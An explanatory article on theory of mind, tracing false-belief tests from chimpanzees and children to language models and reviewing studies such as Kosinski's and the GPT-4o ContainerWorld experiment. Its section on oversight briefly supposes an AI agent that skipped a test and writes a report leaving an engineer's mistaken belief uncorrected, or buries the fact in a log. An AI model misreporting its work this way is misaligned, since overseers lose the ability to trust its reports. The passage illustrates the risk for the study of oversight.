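# Theory of mind in AI systems: how to test whether a model represents what others believe, and what this means for explanation and oversight

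## What theory of mind is, and why explaining and overseeing AI draw on it

Theory of mind is the capacity to represent what another being believes, wants and knows, and to use this to predict, explain or influence what that being does. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. Even if the phone is at home, the onlooker has understood the search correctly, because the woman is acting on her belief about where the phone is.

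Psychologists have studied theory of mind in apes and children since the late 1970s. More recently, AI researchers have adopted the psychologists' tests and much of their vocabulary to study language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

### From chimpanzees to false beliefs

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper on chimpanzees by the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978). On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because whoever infers them can use the inferences to predict behaviour. They wanted to know whether a chimpanzee had such a theory at all, and left its accuracy and completeness for later.

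Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had been tested in laboratories for ten years. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach some bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the cage, or lay behind a box, which in the last tape was filled with heavy cement blocks. The trainer froze the end of each tape, set out two photographs, one of them showing a solution, and left the room so that he could not give the answer away. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the tape with the cement blocks. In further tests, the actor struggled to get out of a locked cage or shivered beside a faulty heater, and she consistently picked the photographs of the key and the lit wick.

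Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and credited him with knowing how to get it. They acknowledged that the first experiment could not rule out other explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would do, without considering what he knew. The philosopher Andrews recounts in *Do Apes Read Minds* that commentators on the paper pressed the objection harder, arguing that Sarah could simply have been solving the problems herself.

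Suppose A knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees B hunting for food. A may well expect B to go to the basket, but Bloom and German (2000) point out in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* that A can predict this from the chocolate's location alone. Someone who tracks B's mind and someone who tracks only the world will make the same predictions unless B believes something false.

Three philosophers, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, independently proposed tests of this general kind in their commentaries on the chimpanzee paper. Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, modelled his on a Punch and Judy show. Punch is about to push a box over a cliff, thinking that Judy is inside. The children in the audience squeal with delight because they saw her slip out while his back was turned. Dennett proposed a similar test for chimpanzees, in which the animal watches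 someone move a banana from one box to another. The test is whether the chimpanzee expects the experimenter who comes back for the banana to go to the wrong box.

Dennett saw that it would be difficult to find out what a chimpanzee expects. According to Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, the notes to a podcast interview with him, he thought that such tests should look for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter, because answers to spoken questions would be impossible to interpret. Psychologists adopted his idea about false beliefs but mostly ignored his warning about questions. The problem is severe for researchers who test language models, because nearly all of a model's behaviour is text.

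The Austrian psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the proposal into an experiment with children in 1983. In their best-known version, a puppet named Maxi puts away a piece of chocolate and leaves, and his mother moves it while he is out. When Maxi returns, the experimenter asks the children where Maxi will look. According to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two such sketches, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten where the object was at the start, so poor memory does not explain most of the errors.

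### The Sally-Anne story

In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith created the version that became standard. They wanted a story simple enough to use with autistic children, and they acted it out with two dolls.

Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. Then Sally comes back. Where is the marble, and where will Sally look for it?

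A child who has followed the marble can say that it is in the box. But Sally will look in the basket. She saw the marble go in there and did not see Anne take it out, so she still thinks it is there. A child who says Sally will look in the box has credited her with knowledge that only the child and Anne have. Psychologists call the tendency to assume that others know what we know the curse of knowledge, and adults have it too, in milder forms.

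Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tested 61 children. Of the 27 without any diagnosis, 23 gave the right answer (85%), as did 12 of the 14 children with Down syndrome (86%). Only 4 of the 20 autistic children did (20%). Because the children with Down syndrome did so well, a general learning difficulty could not easily explain the autistic children's failure. Many researchers concluded that autism impairs theory of mind in particular. That conclusion has since become less secure, partly because some autistic children pass in every study.

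Researchers also dispute what failure shows about other children. Bloom and German list what a child must do besides reason about Sally's mind: follow two characters through a narrative, remember both hiding places, and understand that the experimenter is asking where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. They also cite an experiment in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, although no one in it has a false belief. Bloom and German therefore hold that failing a false-belief test is not necessarily good evidence about how well a child or an animal understands minds, but that passing is. Researchers disagree about whether passing is equally good evidence for a system whose training text contains countless retellings of the story.

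Ordinary children generally start passing false-belief tests at around age four, according to an analysis of 178 studies cited by Andrews. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children all over the world shift from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, though somewhat earlier in some places than in others. The evidence about younger children is less settled. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that fifteen-month-old infants looked longer when an actor searched for an object where it really was than when she searched where she had left it, as though the first surprised them. Some psychologists take this as evidence that infants understand false beliefs, but according to the encyclopedia, most still think theory of mind develops in the preschool years. The same entry reports that apes understand what others want and whether others know something,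 but that it is doubtful they understand false beliefs.

Understanding false belief is also only one step in learning about other minds. Preschoolers in North America and Europe usually understand first that people can want different things, then that people can hold different beliefs, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, then that someone can believe something false, and finally that someone can hide what they feel. In China, Japan and Singapore, children tend to understand ignorance before differences of belief. The distinction between ignorance and false belief matters for explanation, because a listener who has never heard of a fact needs different help from one who has it wrong.

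### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket. A second-order belief, the simplest kind of higher-order belief, is a belief about a first-order belief, as when Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

A small change to the story shows the difference between the levels. Suppose Sally looks back through the window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her. Sally now knows the marble is in the box and will look there. Anne thinks Sally still believes it is in the basket, so she expects Sally to look in the basket. Anyone who follows the story has to keep Sally's true belief separate from Anne's mistaken belief about it.

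Children generally manage questions like this about two years after they pass the first-order test. The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism* mentions a 1989 study by Baron-Cohen in which autistic children also did worse than others on this second-order task. Mental states can be nested further, as in Premack and Woodruff's example, "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win". They judged that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable. Ordinary deception often needs two steps. A bluffing poker player cares what the opponent thinks, and also whether the opponent thinks this is a bluff.

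### Two accounts of how people do it

One long-standing answer is that people have something like a theory of how minds work. They know, perhaps without being able to state it, that seeing leads to believing and that people act on their beliefs to get what they want. They infer what Sally will do from generalisations like these and the facts of the case. This view is called theory-theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* explains that Adam Morton introduced the name in 1980 to stress that the claim "folk psychology is a theory" is itself a theory, and not an obviously true one.

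The main rival to theory-theory is simulation theory. Its forerunners include David Hume and Adam Smith on sympathy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* dates the modern version to 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper against theory-theory. On their view, people need little general knowledge of what makes others tick because, in the words of an older version of that entry, "We just do the ticking for them." According to *Theory of Mind*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, people create pretend versions of another person's mental states, run them through their own mental machinery, and ascribe some of the results to that person. To predict where Sally will look for the marble, they imagine having put it in the basket and seen nothing since, then notice where they would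 look.

If the simulator's own knowledge leaks into the pretence, simulation gives the wrong answer, "the box". A theorist can make the same mistake by getting the facts about Sally wrong, so the error alone does not distinguish the two accounts. Premack and Woodruff had met a version of this problem with Sarah and suggested varying the actor. If her choices changed with the actor, she could not merely be working out what she herself would do. They still doubted that one could separate empathy from theory of mind once the animal imagined acting *as* a three-year-old or *as* another chimpanzee, since this already requires some knowledge of what such a creature knows.

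The name "theory of mind" seems to take the theorists' side, a criticism made in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*. Most researchers now use the term anyway, to refer to the capacity itself, however a mind or machine achieves it.

### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is an AI system made of a large network of adjustable numbers. Its developers tune these numbers on an enormous body of writing until the model is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model can write by adding one predicted piece after another. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Today's chatbots are built on language models, and so are AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

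A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Given the Sally-Anne story, an ordinary language model may immediately answer "the basket", while a reasoning model may first write that Sally left before Anne moved the marble. People can read the trace, but it may not match the process that produced the answer.

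Training a system to predict text might teach it to track what people believe, even though this isn't an explicit goal of the training. Much text is about people acting on their beliefs, which are often false, and a system that tracked those beliefs would predict such text better than one that didn't. This gives some reason to expect the ability, but doesn't guarantee that training has produced it.

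Theory of mind in this sense also implies nothing about consciousness. The claim that a model represents a user's mistaken belief is about what information the model contains and how the model uses it. A reader who is certain that models feel nothing can still ask whether a model keeps track of what Sally thinks.

### Informing, misleading and oversight

Explanation draws on theory of mind because a good explainer has to know what the listener doesn't know. Well before the age at which they pass the Sally-Anne test, children show some ability to adjust what they convey to what the listener knows. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, which Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When they later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards the shelf if the parent had not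 seen the toy put there.

The same knowledge can also be used to deceive. Wimmer and Perner's 1983 sketches included a further step that most retellings leave out. The returning character, who wrongly thinks the object is still in its first place, wants either to tell a friend where it is or to deceive a rival. He will send the friend to the first place, where the object no longer is, and accidentally send the rival to the place where it actually is. Among children who had correctly predicted where he would search, 85% of answers about where he would send the other person were also correct, regardless of age. Both predictions follow from the same representation of his belief, combined with a friendly or hostile intention. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also links children's growing theory of mind to their friendships, their lying and their strategies for persuading others.

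Theory of mind matters for AI oversight because of this double use. An overseer is a person, or a weaker AI system acting for people, who checks what a model does. Nobody can retrace every step of a long task, so overseers rely heavily on the model's own account of its work. Suppose an engineer believes that an AI agent ran all the tests on a program, when it skipped one. An agent that represents her belief can identify the skipped test as what she most needs to hear about. It could also use that representation to write a report that leaves her mistake uncorrected. An agent that doesn't represent her beliefs would have trouble misleading her on purpose, but it might still leave her uninformed by burying the skipped test on the fourth page of a log.

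## Deciding what would count as a theory of mind in a machine

A chatbot reads the Sally-Anne story and answers "the basket". People who agree that this is the right answer can still disagree about whether it shows a theory of mind, because they mean different things by the term. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the dispute about language models to this difference in meaning. They compare it to asking whether a model has learned to multiply. One person might only want to know whether the model gets the products right, while another might want to know whether it multiplies the way people do. A table of memorised products would not meet the second standard, even if every entry were correct.

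Researchers use three standards for theory of mind in a machine. The first requires only the right behaviour. The second requires a causal model in which mental states produce actions. The third requires the right kind of internal mechanism, however good the behaviour. Claims for and against theory of mind in language models can both be true of the same model when they rely on different standards. Hu and colleagues observe that most claims in favour rest on behaviour, while most claims against use altered stories to argue that the underlying computation is unlike ours.

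### Judging by behaviour

The best-known defence of the behavioural standard comes from Daniel Dennett, whose Punch and Judy example helped to start false-belief testing. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a method of prediction he called the intentional strategy, or intentional stance. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. A chess player can predict in this way that a computer will not take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so, without knowing anything about the computer's circuits. For Dennett, really being a believer consists only in behaving in ways that are "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy.

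Dennett was writing about belief in general, but his account also applies to theory of mind, because imputing mental states to others means having beliefs about their beliefs. So a chatbot would have a theory of mind if we could reliably predict what it writes, over a wide range of situations, by supposing that it has beliefs about what people believe.

One objection is that this would count everything as having beliefs. A lectern stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett replied that the strategy gives us no predictive power in this case, since we already knew the lectern would not move. His reply also has some force against chatbots. If we could have predicted that a chatbot would answer "the basket" only from how often the Sally-Anne story appears in its training text, then supposing that it tracks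 Sally's belief does not improve the prediction.

The behavioural standard is attractive because it relies on the same evidence people use to judge each other's minds, and it does not count a machine's unfamiliar construction against it. It also suits oversight, since an overseer who worries that an agent will mislead an engineer cares mainly about what the agent will do.

People are easily impressed by machines. The philosopher Ned Block recalls Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock replies. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Hu and colleagues give the example of the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, experimenters conclude that it recognises itself.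 An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, even though the test might still be a good one for children.

Dennett could answer that a robot with one rule is not *voluminously* predictable. He also argued that his criterion, though it looks shallow, severely limits what a genuine believer can be like inside. A thermostat has a state we might call the belief that the room is cold, but if we wire the same device to a water tank, that state is about the water level. If we add eyes, ears, some geography and the job of buying fuel, the device needs an internal organisation so specific that it could hardly run anything except the heating. On this reading, the problem is that the tests are too short. A few dozen stories about misplaced objects are far too few to show the voluminous predictability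 Dennett had in mind.

### Judging by mechanism

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in the same year as Dennett's essay, that no amount of behaviour is enough to show that a system is intelligent. Two systems could behave alike in every possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently. His main example is a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. It replies by finding a stored conversation that starts like the present one and reading off the next line. Block held that this machine would not be intelligent, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the people who compiled the list. There are far too many conversations for anyone to build it, but his argument requires only that it be possible in principle.

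In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

Block thought that a mind could work differently from a human one. He imagined Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and contribute to our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He wrote that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". His version of the standard therefore excludes some mechanisms, such as looking up stored answers, but allows many others.

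A stricter version requires the machine to use the same computation as people. Hu and colleagues lean this way, arguing that evaluations should examine how a model computes mental states from observed behaviour and compare this with how people do it. We would learn more from this than from a score on a set of stories, but the standard is hard to apply while psychologists still disagree about how people infer mental states. If people do so by simulating other minds, as simulation theory holds, a machine with an excellent explicit theory of minds would fail the strict test. Applying either version also requires evidence from inside the model, which researchers have only begun to collect.

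### A causal model of minds

The remaining standard lies between these two. A system meets it if it has a model of how mental states cause behaviour and uses that same model both to predict what people will do and to work out why they did it. Theory-theorists hold that people have such a model. John Muchovej, Amanda Royka and their colleagues at Yale propose this standard for machines, and do not require the machine's model to resemble the human one.

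Suppose a man is standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket at the far end of the room. He likes apples, dislikes oranges, and cannot see into either container. A model of his mind, used forwards, predicts his action from what he believes, what he wants and how much effort each option takes. If he believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket holds apples, he will probably cross the room, because he wants an apple enough to walk for it. If he believes that the box holds apples, he will probably take one from there to avoid the walk. The prediction does not depend on what the containers actually hold.

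Used backwards, the model goes from the action to the mind. Say the observer considers only those two beliefs and thinks them equally likely. Under the first belief (apples only in the basket) the man crosses the room with probability 0.9. Under the second (apples in the box) he crosses with probability 0.05, perhaps to stretch his legs. He crosses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the probability of the first belief:

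(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 0.95

So the observer should now be about 95% confident that the man thinks the apples are in the basket. If he had stayed by the box, the same calculation would have made the other belief about 90% likely.

If the observer had initially given the first belief only a 10% chance, the same walk would have raised that to about 67%. Two observers who fully agree on how minds produce actions can therefore still reach different conclusions if they start with different expectations.

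The observer's knowledge of the man's tastes also matters. Someone who doesn't know which fruit he likes can explain the walk by supposing that he wants apples and believes they are in the basket, or that he wants oranges and believes they are there, so an observer has to work out beliefs and desires together.

One advantage of such a model is that it carries over to new situations. Someone who understands why the man crossed the room does not need separate lessons about libraries or car parks. But requiring one for every judgement may be too strict, since people may sometimes rely on simple cues.

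### Machines built to infer mental states

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) turned the causal pattern into a program and compared its answers with people's. The method is often called Bayesian inverse planning because it works backwards from what someone did to the plan behind it.

In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office. He can see a Korean food truck in the near parking spot, but a building hides the far spot, where a Lebanese truck is parked. On some days a Mexican truck comes too. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was in the far spot, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

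The program assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs sensibly, and usually chooses the action that best balances the food he expects against the steps he must take. For a single action it computes:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

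The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and percepts are what the student sees. From right to left, the factors are the observer's starting expectations, what the student would see from where he is, how that would change his beliefs, and what he would then do. The program scores every combination of beliefs and desires this way, giving higher scores to those that make the observed path likely.

Baker and colleagues compared the program's answers with the average judgements of 16 people on 73 variations of the scene. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was .91 for desires and .78 for beliefs. When they built in the assumption that the student always knew where the trucks were, the program's correlation with people's judgements about beliefs fell to roughly zero.

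They also tried a simple rule that turned the direction of the student's movement directly into a rating, without representing any mental states. The rule matched people's judgements about beliefs (.77) almost as well as the full program did, but it did worse on desires (.62). In a second experiment, participants had to infer where three food carts were from the path of someone who could see them. The full program reached .91 and the rule only .61, even though the researchers had refitted the rule for the new task. No one could have told the program from the rule using only the belief judgements in the first experiment.

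Baker's team wrote their causal model by hand. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead built ToMnet, a neural network meant to learn about other agents by watching them. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in the past, a second summarises what it has done in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict its next moves. The agents were simple AI programs that moved around grid-shaped mazes and collected coloured objects.

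The researchers built a Sally-Anne test into the mazes. An agent saw its favourite object but had to walk away to reach another goal first. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened close by, the agent saw it and was much less likely to turn back towards the old spot. If it happened out of view, the agent turned back as though nothing had changed. ToMnet could see the whole maze, including every swap, yet it correctly predicted that the agent would act on its outdated belief. ToMnet's predictions showed the same pattern even when its training had included no swaps.

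ToMnet tended to overestimate how much distant swaps would affect an agent, so the separation was imperfect. A later version could also report what an agent believed, but it needed training on the agents' own reports of their beliefs, which the researchers acknowledge are much harder to get in the real world.

Rabinowitz and colleagues said explicitly that they were not trying to give their network a causal model and a procedure for inverting it. Still, the network, trained only to predict behaviour, learned to distinguish what was true from what an agent could have known. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a review, contrasts humans, who build causal models of the world, with language models, which it describes as "statistical inference machines". That is a fair description of how language models are trained, but the earlier result suggests that it may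 not describe what they learn.

In June 2026 Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offered a definition meant to cover all such systems. Let 𝒜 be the set of possible agents, ℰ the set of possible environments, ℳ a set of models and 𝒪 a set of "insights", such as an agent's intention, emotional state or next decision. Machine theory of mind is then the problem of learning a mapping

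f : 𝒜 × ℰ → ℳ, where each model m in ℳ is itself a mapping m : ℰ → 𝒪

In the food-truck case, f takes the student and his campus and returns a model of the student. Given the layout of the trucks, that model returns what he wants and where he will go. In a second version of the definition, f takes the agent, or the class of agents it belongs to, and the environment is an input only when the model is applied. Both f and the models can change as the observer learns.

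The definition alone does not decide between the three standards, because a table of stored answers is also a mapping from environments to insights. Cuzzolin adds eight principles that narrow the definition. Among other things, the machine should keep learning throughout its life, start from its own way of thinking when it knows nothing about someone, look for evidence to settle ambiguities, handle beliefs about beliefs, and represent its own uncertainty. These are sensible aims for an engineer, but some look too strong as conditions for having a theory of mind at all, since a model that stopped learning might still understand people perfectly well.

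### Testing GPT-4o in two matching worlds

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) applied the causal-model standard to a language model in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They looked for three properties. A *coherent* theory of mind combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. An *abstract* one works the same way when surface details change. A *consistent* one uses the same model to predict actions and to infer mental states from them, so the mental states it infers from an action are ones that would have led it to predict that action.

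Their first setting, ContainerWorld, is the room with the box and the basket. The box is beside the character and the basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, which gives nine arrangements. The character may hold any of nine beliefs about the arrangement, and he likes apples, oranges or both. That makes 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 cases. For each case, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket".

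The second setting, MovieWorld, has 243 cases that match the first set one for one. The character is at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. A film may be action, romance or action-romance, which correspond to apples, oranges or both in the first set. Waiting replaces walking as the drawback.

GPT-4o did fairly well on coherence. In both worlds, its predictions agreed better with a rule-based model that used beliefs, desires and costs than with simpler models that left some of these out. The test was not very demanding, since the full model predicts "box" in 85% of the ContainerWorld cases. This is because the character has reason to cross the room to the basket only if he likes just one fruit, thinks the box holds only the other, and thinks the basket has some of the one he likes. But a rule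 that always answered "box" fitted GPT-4o's answers less well than the full model did, so GPT-4o was doing more than repeating the most common answer. It agreed with the full model noticeably less in MovieWorld.

The researchers tested abstractness by checking how well GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers to the matching questions in the other. If GPT-4o had been using one general model, the correlations should have been close to 1.

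| What GPT-4o had to give | Correlation between the worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | .39 | .20 to .57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over reasonably well.

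Perhaps GPT-4o had several narrow theories of mind, one for each kind of situation. The consistency study addressed this possibility by comparing GPT-4o's answers within a single world. The researchers used Bayes' rule to infer mental states from GPT-4o's own action predictions, then compared these with the mental states GPT-4o inferred when asked directly. A system might have a causal model without following Bayes' rule, so they also used a more lenient test. They gave GPT-4o the mental states it had inferred from an action and checked whether it then predicted that action. It fell short of the ceiling on both measures in both worlds.

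Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, and that its social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind. "Unrelated" is a strong word here, because falling short of a ceiling shows only that the predictions and inferences do not fit together perfectly.

### Whether GPT-4o's failure rules out a theory of mind

ContainerWorld differs from the film world in whether a person can take only the part he likes. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can open a box containing both and take an apple, but someone who likes action films and dislikes romance cannot watch only the action half of an action-romance. If he believes that the early film is a mixture and the later one is pure action, he might well wait, although his counterpart in ContainerWorld would stay by the box. A person who understood both characters perfectly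 could therefore answer the two questions differently.

Expectations differ as well. Most people like both apples and oranges, whereas tastes in films vary more. As the one-in-ten example showed, the same causal model gives different results when the starting probabilities differ. This could partly explain the very low correlation for desires. It can't explain the correlation of .48 for actions, because the question there stated the character's beliefs and desires. Different views about how burdensome walking and waiting are might explain part of that result.

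The lenient consistency check avoids all these difficulties because it doesn't compare fruit with films or depend on starting probabilities. If GPT-4o attributes a man's walk to a belief, but would have predicted from that same belief that he would stay put, its explanation conflicts with its own prediction. This is the best evidence in the study against a single causal model, and it also counts against the idea that GPT-4o had a sound but narrow model for each world.

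Muchovej and colleagues report no human participants on these tasks, so the ceiling is an ideal rather than a measured human score. Baker and colleagues compared their program with averages over 16 people, which smooth out individual slips. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on altered false-belief stories that researchers had assumed they would find trivial, though still better than the language models did. They recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. Most adults would probably be more consistent than GPT-4o about a man and two containers of fruit, but it is less clear that they would score close to 1 across both worlds.

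A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which many errors on altered false-belief stories came from a poor understanding of the physical world, such as what someone can see through a transparent bag. Stating such facts explicitly removed many of the errors. Similarly, GPT-4o may have been worse at weighing an 85-minute wait than at representing what the festival-goer believed.

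So the failure to transfer is good evidence that GPT-4o lacked a fully general theory of mind, but weaker evidence that it had none. It makes sense to treat the causal-model standard as a matter of degree, judged by how many kinds of situation a system handles and how well its predictions fit its explanations. Even a narrow ability can matter in practice, because an agent that reasons poorly about film festivals could still exploit the engineer's mistake about the skipped test.

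The study also used an old model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o tested that November. The researchers expected other language models to perform similarly but did not test any, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The nearest evidence comes from a different test, in which models had to act on what others knew instead of describing it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) reports that models released before mid-2025 failed every task, while more recent ones matched humans at modelling what others know. This is a large change in behaviour since GPT-4o, but it does not show whether the newer models also have a more unified picture of how minds work. Finding out would require testing them in both worlds, in both directions, and asking people the same questions.

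## Testing models with stories, and ruling out shortcuts

Most evidence about theory of mind in language models comes from short stories followed by a question. These tests are easy to run and mark, and they apply the behavioural standard directly. But a model may answer correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs, or incorrectly because of something in the story that has little to do with beliefs, so a good test has to guard against both.

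### What a sound test needs

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023; final version in *PNAS*, 2024) gave eleven language models a set of similar stories. In one, a woman named Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without opening the bag.

The model had to complete two sentences. One, in which Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, tests whether the model has followed the facts, and the right answer is "popcorn". The other, in which she phones a friend to say what she has found a bag full of, tests whether the model has followed her belief, and the right answer is "chocolate". Psychologists call this an unexpected-contents task, as distinct from an unexpected-transfer task like the Sally-Anne story, in which someone moves an object.

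A model could arrive at "chocolate" by guessing, by repeating the label, or by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three controls in which Sam's belief is true. In one she looks inside before she reads the label. In another the label is correct. In the last, a cousin phones to tell her that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes it. Simple rules that ignore Sam's mind fail at least one of the four stories:

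| Way of answering | False label, bag unopened | Sam looks inside | Label is correct | Cousin tells her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the label | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Name the real contents | wrong | right | right | right |
| Assume that Sam is wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Work out what Sam believes | right | right | right | right |

Kosinski also reversed each story by swapping popcorn and chocolate, in case a model tended to answer with one of the words regardless of the story. That made eight stories, and a model solved the task only if it got all eight right. A model guessing between two answers would do that (1/2)⁸ = 1/256 of the time, or about 0.4%. Kosinski required correct answers to the factual question for each story as well, which made sixteen answers and lowered the chance of guessing them all to 1 in 65,536.

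Averaging the answers instead would hide the problem. A model that always named the real contents would be right about Sam's belief in six of the eight stories and score 75%, even though it was making the same mistake that three-year-olds make about Sally.

However, all-or-nothing scoring heavily penalizes occasional mistakes. If a model gets each of a task's 16 answers right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve only 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72% of the tasks.

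The text also has to be new, because a model may have memorised any story that was on the internet when its developers collected the training data. A research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. Once researchers publish their stories, developers may train later models on them, so each new round of testing needs new ones.

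Finally, a test needs a human comparison group that answers the same questions under the same marking rules. Kosinski instead compared the models with averages from earlier studies of children, and acknowledged that his marking was stricter than is usual in such studies.

### The first high scores

Kosinski's battery had 40 tasks, half about unexpected contents and half about unexpected transfers. The older and smaller models solved none. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT each solved 20%. GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%, which Kosinski likened to the performance of six-year-olds. It solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

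The controls sharply lowered the older model's score. On the first version of the stories, GPT-3-davinci-003 scored 90% and GPT-4 scored 95%, so the two models looked almost equal. GPT-3-davinci-003 fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories at the request of reviewers, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. After both changes, GPT-4 scored 75%.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 stories one sentence at a time. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. After the sentence about the move, GPT-4 changed its answer about where the cat was but still predicted that John would look in the basket. This is better evidence than a single final answer because it shows that the two answers diverged just when John's belief became false. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language, but acknowledged that models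 could have solved some tasks by recalling similar stories or using unknown patterns in the wording.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, added the missing human comparison, with 1,907 participants across their experiments. They tested people and models on false belief, irony, hints, social blunders and "strange stories", in which the reader must explain why a character says something that isn't literally true. People and models all scored almost perfectly on false belief. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but lower on social blunders.

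In one of the blunder stories, Jill has put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct was "no". GPT-4 usually recognised that Jill would be hurt, but replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every such question right. It had evidently made the inference but been too cautious to commit to it.

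The open model LLaMA2-70B appeared to beat people on the same test, with a perfect score in all but one of its runs. But the right answer to the question about knowledge was always "no", so a model that attributed ignorance to everyone would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues concluded from follow-up tests that LLaMA2's superiority was illusory and may have come from this bias. The unbalanced answer key also made the stronger model look worse than people.

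According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, critics have objected that GPT-4 had probably seen these tests in training. The objection is reasonable for the published items. But Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items with the same logic and different content, and GPT-4 did about as well on those, so memorised wording can't explain much of its score. The same review describes ToMBench, a set of tests written from scratch. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task in it.

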